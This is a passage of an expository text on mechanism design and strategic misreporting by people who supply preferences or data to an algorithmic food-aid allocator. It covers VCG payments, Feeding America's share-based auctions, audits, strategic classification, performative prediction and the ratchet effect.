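Fickinger and colleagues study what changes when people teach a system through actions that also affect them. Each person i picks the demonstration τ_i that maximises

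β · R_i(τ_i) + E[R_i(g(τ_i, τ_−i))]

Here R_i is her reward, τ_−i is what everyone else demonstrates, and g is the method that turns the demonstrations into the system's behaviour. E averages over any randomness in that method. The weight β measures how much the direct results of her demonstration matter to her compared with what the system does later, and it is zero in a survey about imaginary charities.

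Suppose all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if β is greater than M, nobody can gain by misleading the system, whatever method it uses. For a single choice, the reasoning is short. Picking anything other than her favourite costs her at least one point of direct reward, which counts as β. The most a lie can achieve is to move the system from an option worth 0 to one worth M, so the lie costs more than it brings in. (If she has two equal favourites, she can still choose between them with the system in mind.)

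The condition is demanding. M is the largest reward in a single step, so over T steps a person can gain up to M × T by lying, and by the same reasoning β has to exceed M × T. When rewards need not be whole numbers, the single-step threshold becomes M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best and second-best options. For example, if someone's favourite is worth 1 and her second choice 0.95, β has to exceed 20.

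Smaller values of β still help, as a vote with three voters and three options shows. The option with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. Say a voter values the options at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and one of the other voters votes for her second choice and the other for her third. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins, which is worth 0.40, so with β = 0 she votes falsely. With β = 1 she also gets the value of the option she votes for. An honest vote is then worth 0.33 + 0.50 = 0.83 and a false one 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, so she votes honestly.

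Fickinger and colleagues call a voter's preferences manipulable if her best vote depends on how the others vote. Among all possible sets of three utilities that add up to 1, a third are manipulable when β = 0 and a ninth when β = 1. Only voters who like their top two options almost equally would still misreport. Someone with utilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, for example, gets 0.90 from the false vote and 0.83 from the honest one.

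An allocator's β is likely to be low. If the 45 comparisons from one food project participant had directed real deliveries, and the rule had then handled the 1,760 donations in the project's simulation, β would have been about 0.03. In the grid simulation, the strategic person had reason to be honest only when β was above about 100. But the thresholds that guarantee honesty cover the worst case, in which one person can move the system from her worst outcome to her best, and someone with little influence needs much less discouragement from misreporting.

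A designer can raise β by leaving people in control for longer. In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues consider a system that watches people choose many times and then acts once. If a person's favourite is worth 1 and her second favourite 0.8, then after more than 50 choices, being honest less than 90% of the time leaves her worse off than always being honest. Until the system takes over, however, people choose for themselves and nobody maximises the group's welfare.

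Honest choices can also hide a good compromise. Suppose two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). Each picks their favourite, which is worth 0.6 to the two of them combined, and neither picks the middle option, which is worth 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues propose rewarding people only for options they have not picked before, so that they choose their next favourite each time. This reveals their rankings, but not how strongly they prefer one option to another.

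Another disadvantage of real choices is that they reflect people's circumstances as well as their values. A volunteer with an unreliable car may refuse long drives, and a learner could misclassify this as indifference to poor neighbourhoods. An allocator trained on the real decisions of 412 Food Rescue's dispatchers would have learned to favour convenient recipients, which is the habit the project was meant to correct. People can set such pressures aside when they answer a survey, but they can also lie without penalty.

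Consequences also discourage lying only if the lie hurts the person who tells it. If the pantry director's comparisons sent out real trucks, picking the smaller organisation would sometimes send food to her own pantry, which would reward the same answer she would give to steer the rule. The designer therefore has to know whom each choice affects, and roughly how large those effects are compared with the effects of the learned rule's later decisions.

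### Paying for the effect on others

Payments can make a person take account of how her report affects everyone else. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, developed in separate papers between 1961 and 1973, each person pays an amount equal to the loss her participation causes the others.

Suppose three pantries will share a cold store, which can go in district A or district B. Each pantry reports how much more it values its preferred site than the other.

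| Pantry | Extra value of A | Extra value of B | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | $50 | – | $40 |
| Southside | – | $30 | $0 |
| Eastside | – | $10 | $0 |

A wins by $50 to $40. Without Northside, the store would have gone to B, which is worth $40 to the other two, so Northside pays $40 and gains $10 overall. Southside and Eastside pay nothing because neither changed the result.

Northside gains nothing by exaggerating. If it claims $500, it still gets A and pays $40. If Southside raises its claim to $45, B wins by $55 to $50. Without Southside, A would have won by $50 to $10, so Southside pays the $40 difference for a result worth only $30 to it. A person's report affects what she pays only by changing the outcome, and if that change lowers the group's total value, the payment leaves her worse off.

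This protection does not extend to groups. If Southside and Eastside both claim $100, B wins and would still win if either of them dropped out, so neither pays anything. They get the store where they want it, although A was worth more.

VCG normally requires people to state their values in money, which many cannot do. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, replace the stated values with estimates learned from comparisons. In their main application, a grid operator asks households to adjust their heating or cooling when electricity is short. The adjustment causes discomfort, so here the operator pays the households. The method has five steps:

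1. Choose the K comparisons that will allow the most precise estimates of each household's costs.
2. Ask each household which of the two adjustments in each comparison it prefers.
3. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each household's answers.
4. Choose the allocation with the lowest total estimated cost.
5. Pay each household what its participation saves the others, according to the estimates.

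With probability at least 1 − δ, a household's gain from false answers is at most an error that shrinks in proportion to d√(log(1/δ)/K), where d is the number of features that determine its costs. The bound holds for any pattern of false answers, including one that the household changes as it goes along. It also does not depend on how many allocations are possible. An honest household loses no more than the same error, provided that the payment compares the chosen allocation with one that leaves the household out. (The printed formula minimises over every feasible allocation, including those in which that household does all the work, and the guarantee against loss would then fail.)

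When the operator allocates repeatedly, it alternates between asking questions and using what it has learned, and the periods of use grow longer. The average gain from lying over T rounds then shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

Landolt and colleagues tested the method on simulated households whose true cost parameters lay between 0.1 and 0.5. They compared VCG with a scheme that pays households their own estimated costs. For runs with 1,000 questions per household, the table gives the largest utility gain that one household achieved by answering as if its costs were higher or lower than they were.

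| False cost parameters | Paid its own estimated cost | VCG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 too low | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 too low | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| 0.1 too high | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| 0.2 too high | +0.22 | +0.01 |

The simulation supports the theory but is far from a field test. For a household that answered 45 questions, like a participant in the food data, the error bound would be almost five times as large. The method also assumes the operator knows how noisy each household's answers are, which the operator needs to know to convert estimated utilities into dollars. A household that answers less consistently than the operator assumes will appear to have smaller costs and receive too little. The operator could in principle find the right scale by asking households to compare options that come with different sums of money.

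A more basic objection is that willingness to pay depends on wealth. A well-funded pantry might offer $50 for a load it would find merely useful, while a poor one can afford only $20 for the same load, even though its clients badly need it. VCG would send the load to the richer pantry, and by its definition this result is efficient. Paying people instead of charging them avoids excluding the poor but does not remove the bias. If a poor household would accept a cold evening for $5 and a rich one would want $20, the cheapest allocation leaves the poor household cold.

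*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) gives food banks as an example of a setting where money may be impractical or undesirable, because it could undermine an organisation's mission or worsen inequality. Payments seem defensible for household electricity, which people already buy and sell. But if the allocation is meant to meet need, payments bring back the inequality the allocator is supposed to offset.

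### Credits that only buy the good

Feeding America, a national network of food banks, faced this objection in 2004 when it set out to redesign how it distributes donated food. It knew that charging money for food would reveal what food banks wanted, but it feared that the best fundraisers would then get the most food, so it created its own currency instead. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the redesign. Prendergast, an economist, was a member of the design group.

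Under the old system, food banks waited in a queue, and Feeding America offered each load to the one at the front. A food bank that refused a load still lost its place. The queue gave every area a similar amount of food per poor person, but Feeding America didn't consider what each food bank already had, so it offered Idaho's food bank potatoes when the warehouse there was full of them.

Since 2005, food banks have used a currency called shares to bid for truckloads of food in Feeding America's Choice System. Each food bank's budget is proportional to its "Goal Factor", a measure based mainly on the number of poor people in its area. Sealed-bid auctions take place twice a day, and each winner pays its own bid. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the spent shares to all the food banks in proportion to their Goal Factors. Shares have no use outside the auctions, so a food bank that overbids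 for cereal today has less to spend on pasta tomorrow.

The system penalizes overbidding but, like any pay-as-bid auction, still rewards bidding less than a load is worth. Prendergast argued for charging the second-highest bid, which would have weakened that incentive, but the group preferred a rule that was easier to understand.

Bids revealed differences that Feeding America could not see before. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because many food banks already had all the produce they could use. Prendergast calls food banks "food poor" if they bought less of the expensive food than average. These food banks received 66% more of the cheap food and 10% more of the expensive food than under the old system. This suggests that food moved towards places with greater need, although the label is based on the food banks' purchases, not on a separate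 measure of their supplies.

Smaller food banks appear to have coped well. They could borrow shares and bid jointly, and when Prendergast wrote, nobody had appealed to the committee that Feeding America set up to hear complaints of unfairness. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) found the system still in use 20 years after it began.

Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, estimates the benefit by fitting a model of bidding to 26,617 auctions held between 2014 and 2017 and simulating the old queue. The Choice System raised welfare as much as 32.7% more food would have, and on average 87.9% of food banks were better off. These figures depend on the model, since no comparable group of food banks stayed in the queue. Only 36% of the gain, equivalent to roughly 12% more food, came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load. Another 48% came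 from offering many loads at once, so that food banks could see what was available before deciding.

Credits work under fairly specific conditions. Prendergast stresses that food banks take part indefinitely and that more than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that saves its shares will soon find something worth buying. A patient who needs one kidney has no later auction to save for. The organiser also has to measure need to set budgets, and if recipients supply the figures, they can inflate them.

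The theory behind artificial currencies guarantees good results by assuming that the organiser knows the distribution of each participant's utilities and uses it to set budgets. Dai and colleagues object that organisers would usually estimate these distributions from past behaviour, which people may have distorted if earlier rules gave them a reason to.

Credits are also harder to use for teaching a shared rule than for buying food. A food bank's bid shows what it wants for itself, and Feeding America decided separately, through the Goal Factor, how much each area should get. A designer could give everyone who teaches an allocator 100 points to divide among factors such as poverty, distance and size. The pantry director could not then exaggerate every factor at once. But if she expected the others to put plenty of points on poverty, she could put all of hers on size and still benefit from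 the weight they gave to poverty. Food banks in the auctions cannot rely on each other's bids in this way, because none of them gets food that another paid for.

### Auditing a few allocations

Dai and colleagues ask whether an organiser can do without both money and prior knowledge if it can sometimes check whether a report is true. In their model, K participants compete for one item in each of T rounds. Each participant privately learns how much the item is worth to her in that round, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a number. The organiser gives the item to whoever reports the highest value and may then pay for an audit that reveals its true value to the winner. If the winner exaggerated, the organiser cannot take the item back, but it can exclude her from all future rounds.

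The simplest version audits each winner with a fixed probability p. A lie gains at most 1 unit of value now and carries a probability p of losing all future gains, so anyone who expects to gain more than 1/p units in future rounds will be honest. With p = 0.1, this threshold is 10 units.

A fixed audit rate wastes audits on people with a lot to lose, so Dai and colleagues tie the rate to each person's expected future gains. In the idealised version, someone who expects 50 more units needs an audit after only 2% of her wins, while someone who expects 2 more needs one after half of them. Near the end, even the certainty of being excluded no longer deters a lie, but each person can get away with such a lie only once.

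To set these rates, the organiser has to estimate how often each person would win if everyone were honest, and people may try to distort that estimate. The mechanism therefore lets participants object to it. The others have a reason to complain if the estimate for one person is too high, because she then faces too few audits, and she has a reason to complain if it is too low.

In the equilibrium that Dai and colleagues construct, the total welfare lost is at most K², however many rounds there are, and the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of T, but the constants are large. The table applies their formulas to five participants who win equally often, with a minimum value of 0.5 for any winning report. It assumes accurate estimates of how often people win and doesn't count the audits needed to obtain those estimates.

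| Rounds | Audit rule | Expected audits | Most welfare that could be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Fixed 10% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 10,000 | Adaptive | about 3,400 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | Fixed 10% | 100,000 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | Adaptive | about 8,200 | 25 |

Over 10,000 rounds, the adaptive rule would audit about a third of all allocations, and audits become rare only over very long periods. The guarantee also covers one equilibrium and does not rule out worse ones. The organiser can start out knowing nothing about people's utilities, but the participants have to know the distributions of each other's utilities well enough to spot a biased estimate.

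Audits can be imperfect. If every winner can inflate the audited value by the same limited amount, they all exaggerate by that amount, so the ranking of their reports stays the same and the guarantee still holds. Random mistakes are more troubling in practice, because an audit that understates the value could permanently exclude an honest pantry and punish its clients.

Audits are much better at catching inflated claims about the value of a delivery than dishonest answers about who should receive it. Surveys and usage records can show whether a pantry had a use for the produce it requested, but no record can show whether its director really believes that small organisations deserve priority.

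## Misreporting need under a rule already in force

Audits catch only some false claims, so a designer also has to decide how the allocation rule should treat claims that may be false, such as the pantry director's report of 500 clients when she serves 200.

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with the example of school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, so a school might use it to choose between applicants. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The number of books then no longer predicts success as it used to, even though the parents haven't lied.

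Hardt and colleagues describe a game in which a designer first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on observable facts. Each applicant sees the rule and can then spend effort or money to alter those facts. The designer wants decisions that fit the original facts, and the applicant wants to be accepted while spending as little as possible. An applicant who already qualifies changes nothing. Anyone else looks for the change that would get them accepted for the least effort or money, and makes it if acceptance is worth more to them than what they would spend.

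### Raising the bar

Suppose a programme gives aid to households with a need score of 60 or more out of 100. The aid is worth 10 to each household, and each falsified point reduces that benefit by 1, perhaps because of paperwork or the risk of getting caught. A household with a true score of 55 can add 5 points to reach 60 and still come out 5 ahead. A household at 45 would have to add 15 points and would end up 5 worse off, so it reports honestly. Every household above 50 therefore gets aid, and one at exactly 50 would break even by misreporting.

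If the designer foresees this, she can raise the bar to 70. Falsifying is then worthwhile only for households with a true score above 60, so the aid goes to the households the programme was meant for. But those between 60 and 70 have to falsify their scores to get it. A household at 65 spends half the value of the aid to do this, and one at 61 spends nine-tenths.

The table assumes 100 households in each ten-point band from 50 to 100, evenly spread within the band, so 400 meet the intended standard of 60.

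| Bar | Households below 60 that get aid | Falsification costs, households below 60 | Falsification costs, households above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| 65 | 50 | 375 | 125 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Raising the bar doesn't reduce the total cost of falsification here. It moves the cost from households the programme meant to exclude to households it meant to help. (The total stays at exactly 500 only because the households are evenly spread.)

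Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule as the average cost to deserving people of getting accepted. In the example it rises from 0 to 0.31 and then to 1.25 per deserving household. They prove that, in general, any rule that makes more accurate decisions than the rule that would be best if nobody falsified anything also imposes a higher social burden. The proof assumes that it costs more to appear more deserving and nothing to appear less so.

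They conclude that the most accurate rule is often the wrong choice, because its designer counts only the institution's errors. A bar of 65 might be better than either extreme, depending on how bad it is to give aid to a household at 58 compared with making one at 62 falsify three points.

The case for a high bar is weaker still if some people refuse to misreport their need. Suppose half the households at every score always tell the truth. With the bar at 60, the programme wrongly accepts 50 households and wrongly rejects none. Raising the bar to 70 removes those errors but wrongly rejects 50 households that needed the aid and told the truth.

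Falsifying may also cost some groups more than others. If it costs one group 2 per point instead of 1, its members will add at most five points. With the bar at 70, those with true scores between 60 and 65 lose the aid, and those between 65 and 70 get it at twice the cost to other households. Milli and colleagues show that the social burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution makes its decisions more accurate.

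*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) points out that manipulation can also improve decisions if it is easier for the people a programme wants to reach. Some programmes use this deliberately by making applicants go through a tedious procedure. Someone without work loses less income by queuing for a day than someone with a well-paid job, so willingness to queue is some evidence of need.

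With a single score and a known cost, the designer can find the most accurate bar simply by adding ten points. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for a broader class of costs, called separable costs. The cost of a change is an amount that depends only on the new state minus an amount that depends only on the old one, or zero if the difference is negative. For general costs, finding a rule close to the best is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even local optima, rules that no small adjustment would improve, cannot be found in polynomial time unless two classes of problem, P and PLS, are the same. Both results concern the worst case, and a programme that asks a dozen questions may be much easier to solve.

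### Using the data less than the data suggest

Raising the threshold can restore the intended selection only if everyone finds it equally easy to falsify reports. In practice, a report of 500 clients might come from a large, honest pantry or from a small one whose director is willing to exaggerate, and no adjustment to the rule can fully separate the two.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this problem for a rule that decides how much each person gets. In the food example, let η be a pantry's true need, x the need it reports and y the amount of food it receives. The designer chooses a rule of the form

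y = βx + β₀

where β is how strongly the allocation responds to the report. Pantries exaggerate more when exaggeration brings them more food, so they report

x = η + mβγ

Here γ is a pantry's own readiness to exaggerate, and m is how easy the figures are to falsify in general. The designer wants y as close as possible to η, and its loss is the square of the difference.

If γ were the same for every pantry, the designer could subtract the exaggeration and recover each pantry's true need. When γ varies, a higher β makes the reports less informative, because differences in exaggeration account for more of the variation between them.

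Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which m is 1, η and γ both have a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. With the best choice of β₀, the expected penalty is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences in need, and the second is the error from letting exaggeration affect the allocation.

| How the designer treats the reports | β | Expected penalty |
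|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes nobody exaggerates | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits the rule until it matches the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best rule | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A designer who starts at β = 1 will notice that the reports have become unreliable, collect new data and lower β. Pantries respond, and she refits again. If she reaches 0.68 she can stop, because refitting to the reports that pantries make under that rule gives the same rule. Such a rule is called performatively stable.

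She could still do better by setting β slightly below 0.68. At 0.68 the rule already makes the best use of the reports, so a slightly smaller β would make the allocation only negligibly worse if the reports stayed the same. But it also gives pantries less reason to exaggerate, which improves the allocation by more than this small loss. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best rule always puts less weight on the reports than any stable rule with a positive β.

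This rule is hard to keep to because, after pantries have adjusted to a β of 0.59, their reports are more reliable than that value implies, and the best fit to the new data is 0.74. If the designer switches to 0.74 once the reports are in, the penalty falls from 0.29 to 0.26. But if pantries then come to expect 0.74, they exaggerate more, and the penalty rises to 0.37, higher than the 0.29 under the stable rule.

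The commitment is hard to defend inside an organisation because an analyst who recommends the switch would be right about this year's data. An allocator that retrains automatically would break the commitment without anyone deciding to. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that deliberately underuses credit data will lose out to banks that don't, so a competitive market may end up at the stable rule. A public programme with no rivals is better placed to keep the commitment.

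In this example, commitment lowers the penalty by only about 9% compared with the stable rule. The gain can be far larger when the people with the least need are the most inclined to exaggerate. The advice can also reverse if the designer values people's ability to raise their scores, as an employer might if that ability reflects useful effort. This exception is hard to apply to food aid, because skill at filling in forms doesn't indicate hunger.

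### How much people falsify

Björkegren and colleagues summarise two studies that measured misreporting in poverty programmes. Camacho and Conover (2011) found that after local officials in Colombia learned the formula that determined eligibility for a programme, there was manipulation equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also mention anecdotes of people hiding their assets and of "borrowing and lending children".

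In Indonesia, Banerjee and co-authors (2018) found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey, to look less wealthy. This figure concerns a single item, and a score that combines many items would shift by much less if people answered the rest honestly.

The Colombian case also doesn't quite fit the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, in which each applicant bears the burden of their own falsification. An official who knows the formula may be able to alter many households' records with little burden on any of them. Adding more indicators of poverty may not help. Björkegren and colleagues cite Niehaus and co-authors (2013), who found that extra indicators can make targeting worse when officials are corruptible, because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

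Neither study tested a rule designed to withstand falsification. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, did so in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Their app imitated those that lenders use to set credit limits from the way people use their phones. The experiment had four steps:

1. For the first few weeks, the app recorded people's calls, texts and other activity without rewarding any of it.
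2. It then offered randomly chosen payments for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, which showed how easily people could change each one.
3. The researchers fitted two rules for predicting characteristics such as income. The standard rule assumed that behaviour would stay the same. The robust rule minimised the error that would remain after people had responded to it.
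4. Participants could then earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, say, a high earner. Chance determined which rule they faced and whether they could see it.

The robust rule assumes that if an action earns b cents and has a cost parameter of c, a person does b/c more of it. The estimate of c was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so a reward of one cent would produce about 29 extra texts but only about two extra calls. The standard rule for income deducted about 0.4 cents per text sent and added 0.6 cents per call. The robust rule cut the deduction to 0.1 cents, moved some weight to evening texts, which are slightly harder to change, and left the reward for calls almost unchanged.

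The next table gives the typical error in the payments, measured as the root mean squared error across all the characteristics the app tried to predict.

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). A disclosed robust rule had an error only 9.3% (standard error 4.2 percentage points) above that of the secret standard rule. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but the robust rule clearly did better than the standard rule when people could see the rules. For income alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

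Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so neither rule was good at finding high earners. The experiment shows that a designer can make a rule harder to game, but not that the rule sends money to the right people. The weekly payments also averaged less than $4, and people would probably work harder to mislead a programme they relied on for food.

Secrecy worked quite well over these short periods. When people could see the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction, compared with 39% when they could not. But the design limited what people could learn. Nobody who had seen the rule for a characteristic later faced a secret rule for the same one, according to the online appendix to a later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). Hardt and colleagues regard secrecy as fragile because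 rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite press reports of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months and then took $30,000 in one day.

It is expensive to run experiments that measure how hard each behaviour is to change, so the appendix also tests whether hypothetical questions could replace the payments. In the researchers' model, a disclosed rule for income would have an error of $3.88 under the standard method, $3.64 using survey estimates of that difficulty and $3.59 using experimental estimates. For intelligence, the survey-based rule would do no better than the standard one. Asking people how easily they could change their behaviour may therefore be a useful start, but it does not reliably replace watching them do it.

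### When false claims become training data

Björkegren and colleagues warn that retraining with a standard method on data collected under their robust rule may produce a different rule and undo the protection. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe the same problem in lending. When customers change their payment patterns to get a better result from a bank's model, the correlations it learned from past customers no longer hold.

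In the aid example with the bar at 60, the programme's records after a year would contain no households between 50 and 60. All 100 of them would appear at exactly 60, the cheapest score that gets them in, although their true scores average 55. What the allocator learns from these records depends on whether anyone checks them against actual need:

- If staff visit households and measure hardship, retraining will reveal that a reported 60 means less need than before. The new rule will discount that score for everyone, including households that reported it honestly.
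- If nobody checks, the allocator will treat the claims themselves as its measure of need. It will conclude that need has risen most where people falsified most, and the next rule may send more aid there.

The pantry director's report of 500 clients could have the second effect on a forecast of how much food her neighbourhood needs. It could also distort what the allocator learns about other people's values. Suppose a dispatcher knows that the pantry really serves 200 people and sends a delivery to a pantry that serves 300 instead. In the records, the dispatcher chose 300 clients over 500, so a learner that treats the records as accurate will infer that she cares little about size, or even prefers smaller organisations, when she actually chose the larger one.

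## What repeated retraining does to the incentive

An allocator that retrains every few months keeps learning from the same people, and a choice the pantry director makes this month can affect her deliveries for years. She therefore has more reason to distort that choice than if the allocator divided the food only once.

Let δ be how much she values the next round relative to the current one. If a false choice costs her something now and brings the same gain in every later round, those gains are worth

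δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

times the gain from a single round. This multiplier is 1 at δ = 0.5, 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99.

In the shading formula, the multiplier raises the stake B but not the cost c. The person who wants a share of 0.5 when the truthful result is 0.7 has a B/c of 5 for a single round. As one of five people, she would shade by 0.167 if her answer counted once. If it counts in every later round and δ is 0.9, B/c becomes 45 and the formula gives 0.64. That is more than she can shade, so she reports 0. As one of 500, she would shade by 0.018 instead of 0.002. A large group still keeps shading small, but it has to be about nine times as large to have the same effect.

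How long an answer keeps influencing the allocator matters more than how often the allocator retrains. If each retraining halves the weight of older answers, the multiplier at δ = 0.9 drops from 9 to about 1.6. The director can distort her new answers too, but then she faces the downsides of lying every time. Reducing the weight of older answers also makes the estimate noisier, because the allocator loses most of the information honest people gave it.

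### Hiding what one can do

In 1931, the sociologist Stanley Mathewson described a tyre factory where workers paid by the piece raised their earnings to $12 a day. The company cut the rate, and from then on the workers took care to earn no more than $7. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes the trade-off for a firm in a planned economy, where higher output brings a larger reward now but a higher target later.

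*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) added the assumption that the planner cannot promise to ignore what it learns. In the model, a planner deals with a firm for two periods without knowing whether its productivity is high or low. Terms that only just keep a low-productivity firm in business leave a high-productivity firm with a profit. If the planner learns from first-period output that the firm is highly productive, it can take that profit away in the second period. A highly productive firm therefore has a reason to produce less in the first period and pass for an unproductive one.

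In Freixas and colleagues' model, the planner maximises social welfare, which includes the firm's profit, but each dollar it pays the firm has a cost to the rest of society. To get the firm to reveal its ability, the planner may have to pay more for extra output in the first period than would be best if there were no second period. Sometimes even the higher pay fails to do this. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, study a related model in which no first-period scheme leads agents of every ability to reveal their ability.

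An allocator designed to send food where it does the most good can create the same problem. Suppose a pantry usually gets 100 crates a week and copes well when only 60 arrive. The allocator infers that the other 40 would do more good elsewhere, which may be true. A pantry director who foresees this has a reason to make the 60-crate week look far worse than it was.

In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010) tested whether people hide their ability in this way. The 159 participants, recruited from engineering and business schools in France, played either firms that rent out a food stand or skilled workers who run it. A computer played the unskilled workers. The firm charged a low fee in the first stage, saw how much the worker produced, and then chose a low or high fee for a second stage that counted twice as much. A skilled worker who produced a lot in the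 first stage earned 35 units and then 34 if the firm raised the fee, for a total of 69. One who held back earned 22.5 and then 70 if the fee stayed low, for a total of 92.5. A hundred units were worth €1.

Skilled workers chose the low output about 4% of the time when there was only one stage, and 61% of the time when there were two (p = 0.003). They had good reason to, since firms charged the high fee in 98 of the 106 cases after a worker showed skill, but in only 12% of cases after low output. Each time a skilled worker held back, the worker and firm together earned a quarter less than they could have in that stage.

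People steered for money much more readily here than in the experiments where they trained an algorithm. The benefit of hiding their skill was large and easy to work out, and no norm of fairness required workers to reveal it to a firm that would charge them for it. But only 14 people played skilled workers in this version, and four of them never hid their skill. Charness and colleagues also cite an earlier, more complicated experiment by Chaudhuri (1998) in which most participants revealed theirs.

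Competition nearly eliminated the effect. When each worker could choose between two firms, skilled workers produced the high output in all 180 cases, because a firm that raised its fee was likely to lose them. When each firm could choose between two workers, skilled workers produced the high output in 88% of cases, because workers who might not be rehired gain little by hiding their skill. A pantry that depends on a single allocator for most of its food is closer to the version without competition.

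### Learning from someone who plans ahead

Workers in that experiment had one chance to mislead the firm, whereas a pantry that deals with an allocator every week has hundreds. The closest mathematical results come from online advertising, where a seller may offer thousands of slots to the same buyer and has to learn what price she will pay.

Suppose prices run from 0 to 1 and the seller uses binary search, which tries the middle of the remaining range and moves up after a yes and down after a no. The buyer values each slot at 0.9. If she answers honestly, the price rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and soon leaves her almost no benefit. If she refuses the first offer and answers honestly afterwards, the price never rises above 0.5. The lie costs her 0.4 in the first round and saves her about 0.4 in every later round, so it pays if her discount factor δ is above roughly 0.45. *Revenue Optimization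 in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) uses this weakness to show why a seller needs a different method.

In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) ask whether any method would work. They measure how much revenue a seller loses compared with charging an honest buyer the best fixed price. The loss depends on the buyer's horizon, which is the sum of the weights she gives to all the rounds. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, her horizon is at most 10 rounds, however long the relationship lasts. If she doesn't discount, it equals the total number of rounds.

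Amin and colleagues prove that, for some buyers, every learning method loses an amount at least proportional to this horizon. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives the proportion as one-twelfth. Over 1,000 rounds, a seller facing a perfectly patient buyer can lose at least 83 of the 1,000 it could earn at most. The loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the seller's average loss per round never approaches zero. The seller in this model values all rounds equally, so it can succeed only if the buyer cares less about the future than the seller does.

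A simple method works when the buyer is impatient enough. The seller starts at the highest price, lowers it slightly after each refusal and leaves it unchanged after each acceptance. If the price falls slowly, an impatient buyer loses more by holding out than she gains from the lower price. But the guarantee is useful only over a very large number of rounds. For a buyer with a value of 0.9 and δ = 0.9, it limits the seller's loss to about 4% of the possible revenue over a million rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, or about 20 years of weekly deliveries to a pantry, the bound is larger than everything the seller could have earned.

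An allocator could vary the distance a pantry has to drive to collect its food, much as a seller varies a price. The allocator tries to find out how far each pantry is willing to go, and a director who refuses long trips now will get shorter ones later. Advertisers are impatient because a slot loses its value soon after a product launch, but pantries vary in how long they can wait. One with a full cold store can turn down food for two months, while one with empty shelves has to take whatever comes. The allocator would then learn how far the needier pantry is really willing to drive, and send it on the long trips.

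The lower bound does not directly apply here, because the conflict between the director and the allocator is weaker than the one between a buyer and a seller. The seller wants all of the buyer's surplus, whereas an allocator that maximises social welfare counts the director's benefit as part of its goal. It uses what it learns against her only when someone else needs the food or the nearby donor more, though that will happen often when goods are scarce.

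### Who moves first

How fast the allocator updates also affects who adapts to whom. In a leader-follower game, the leader moves first and chooses the action that will turn out best once the follower has responded. Research on strategic classification usually treats the designer as the leader.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the side that updates less often becomes the leader, and the other side responds to it. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails that get past it. If it retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, there is no point in beating today's filter, so they have to write emails that will do well against a filter retrained on those emails.

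In one standard case, where the designer predicts a yes-or-no outcome by logistic regression and people can alter their data but not the outcome, both sides prefer that people lead and the designer responds. A plausible reason is that people see little point in exaggerating when retraining will soon cancel the effect. Frankel and Kartik's argument for committing in advance, which they made for inflated reports, therefore doesn't hold in every setting.

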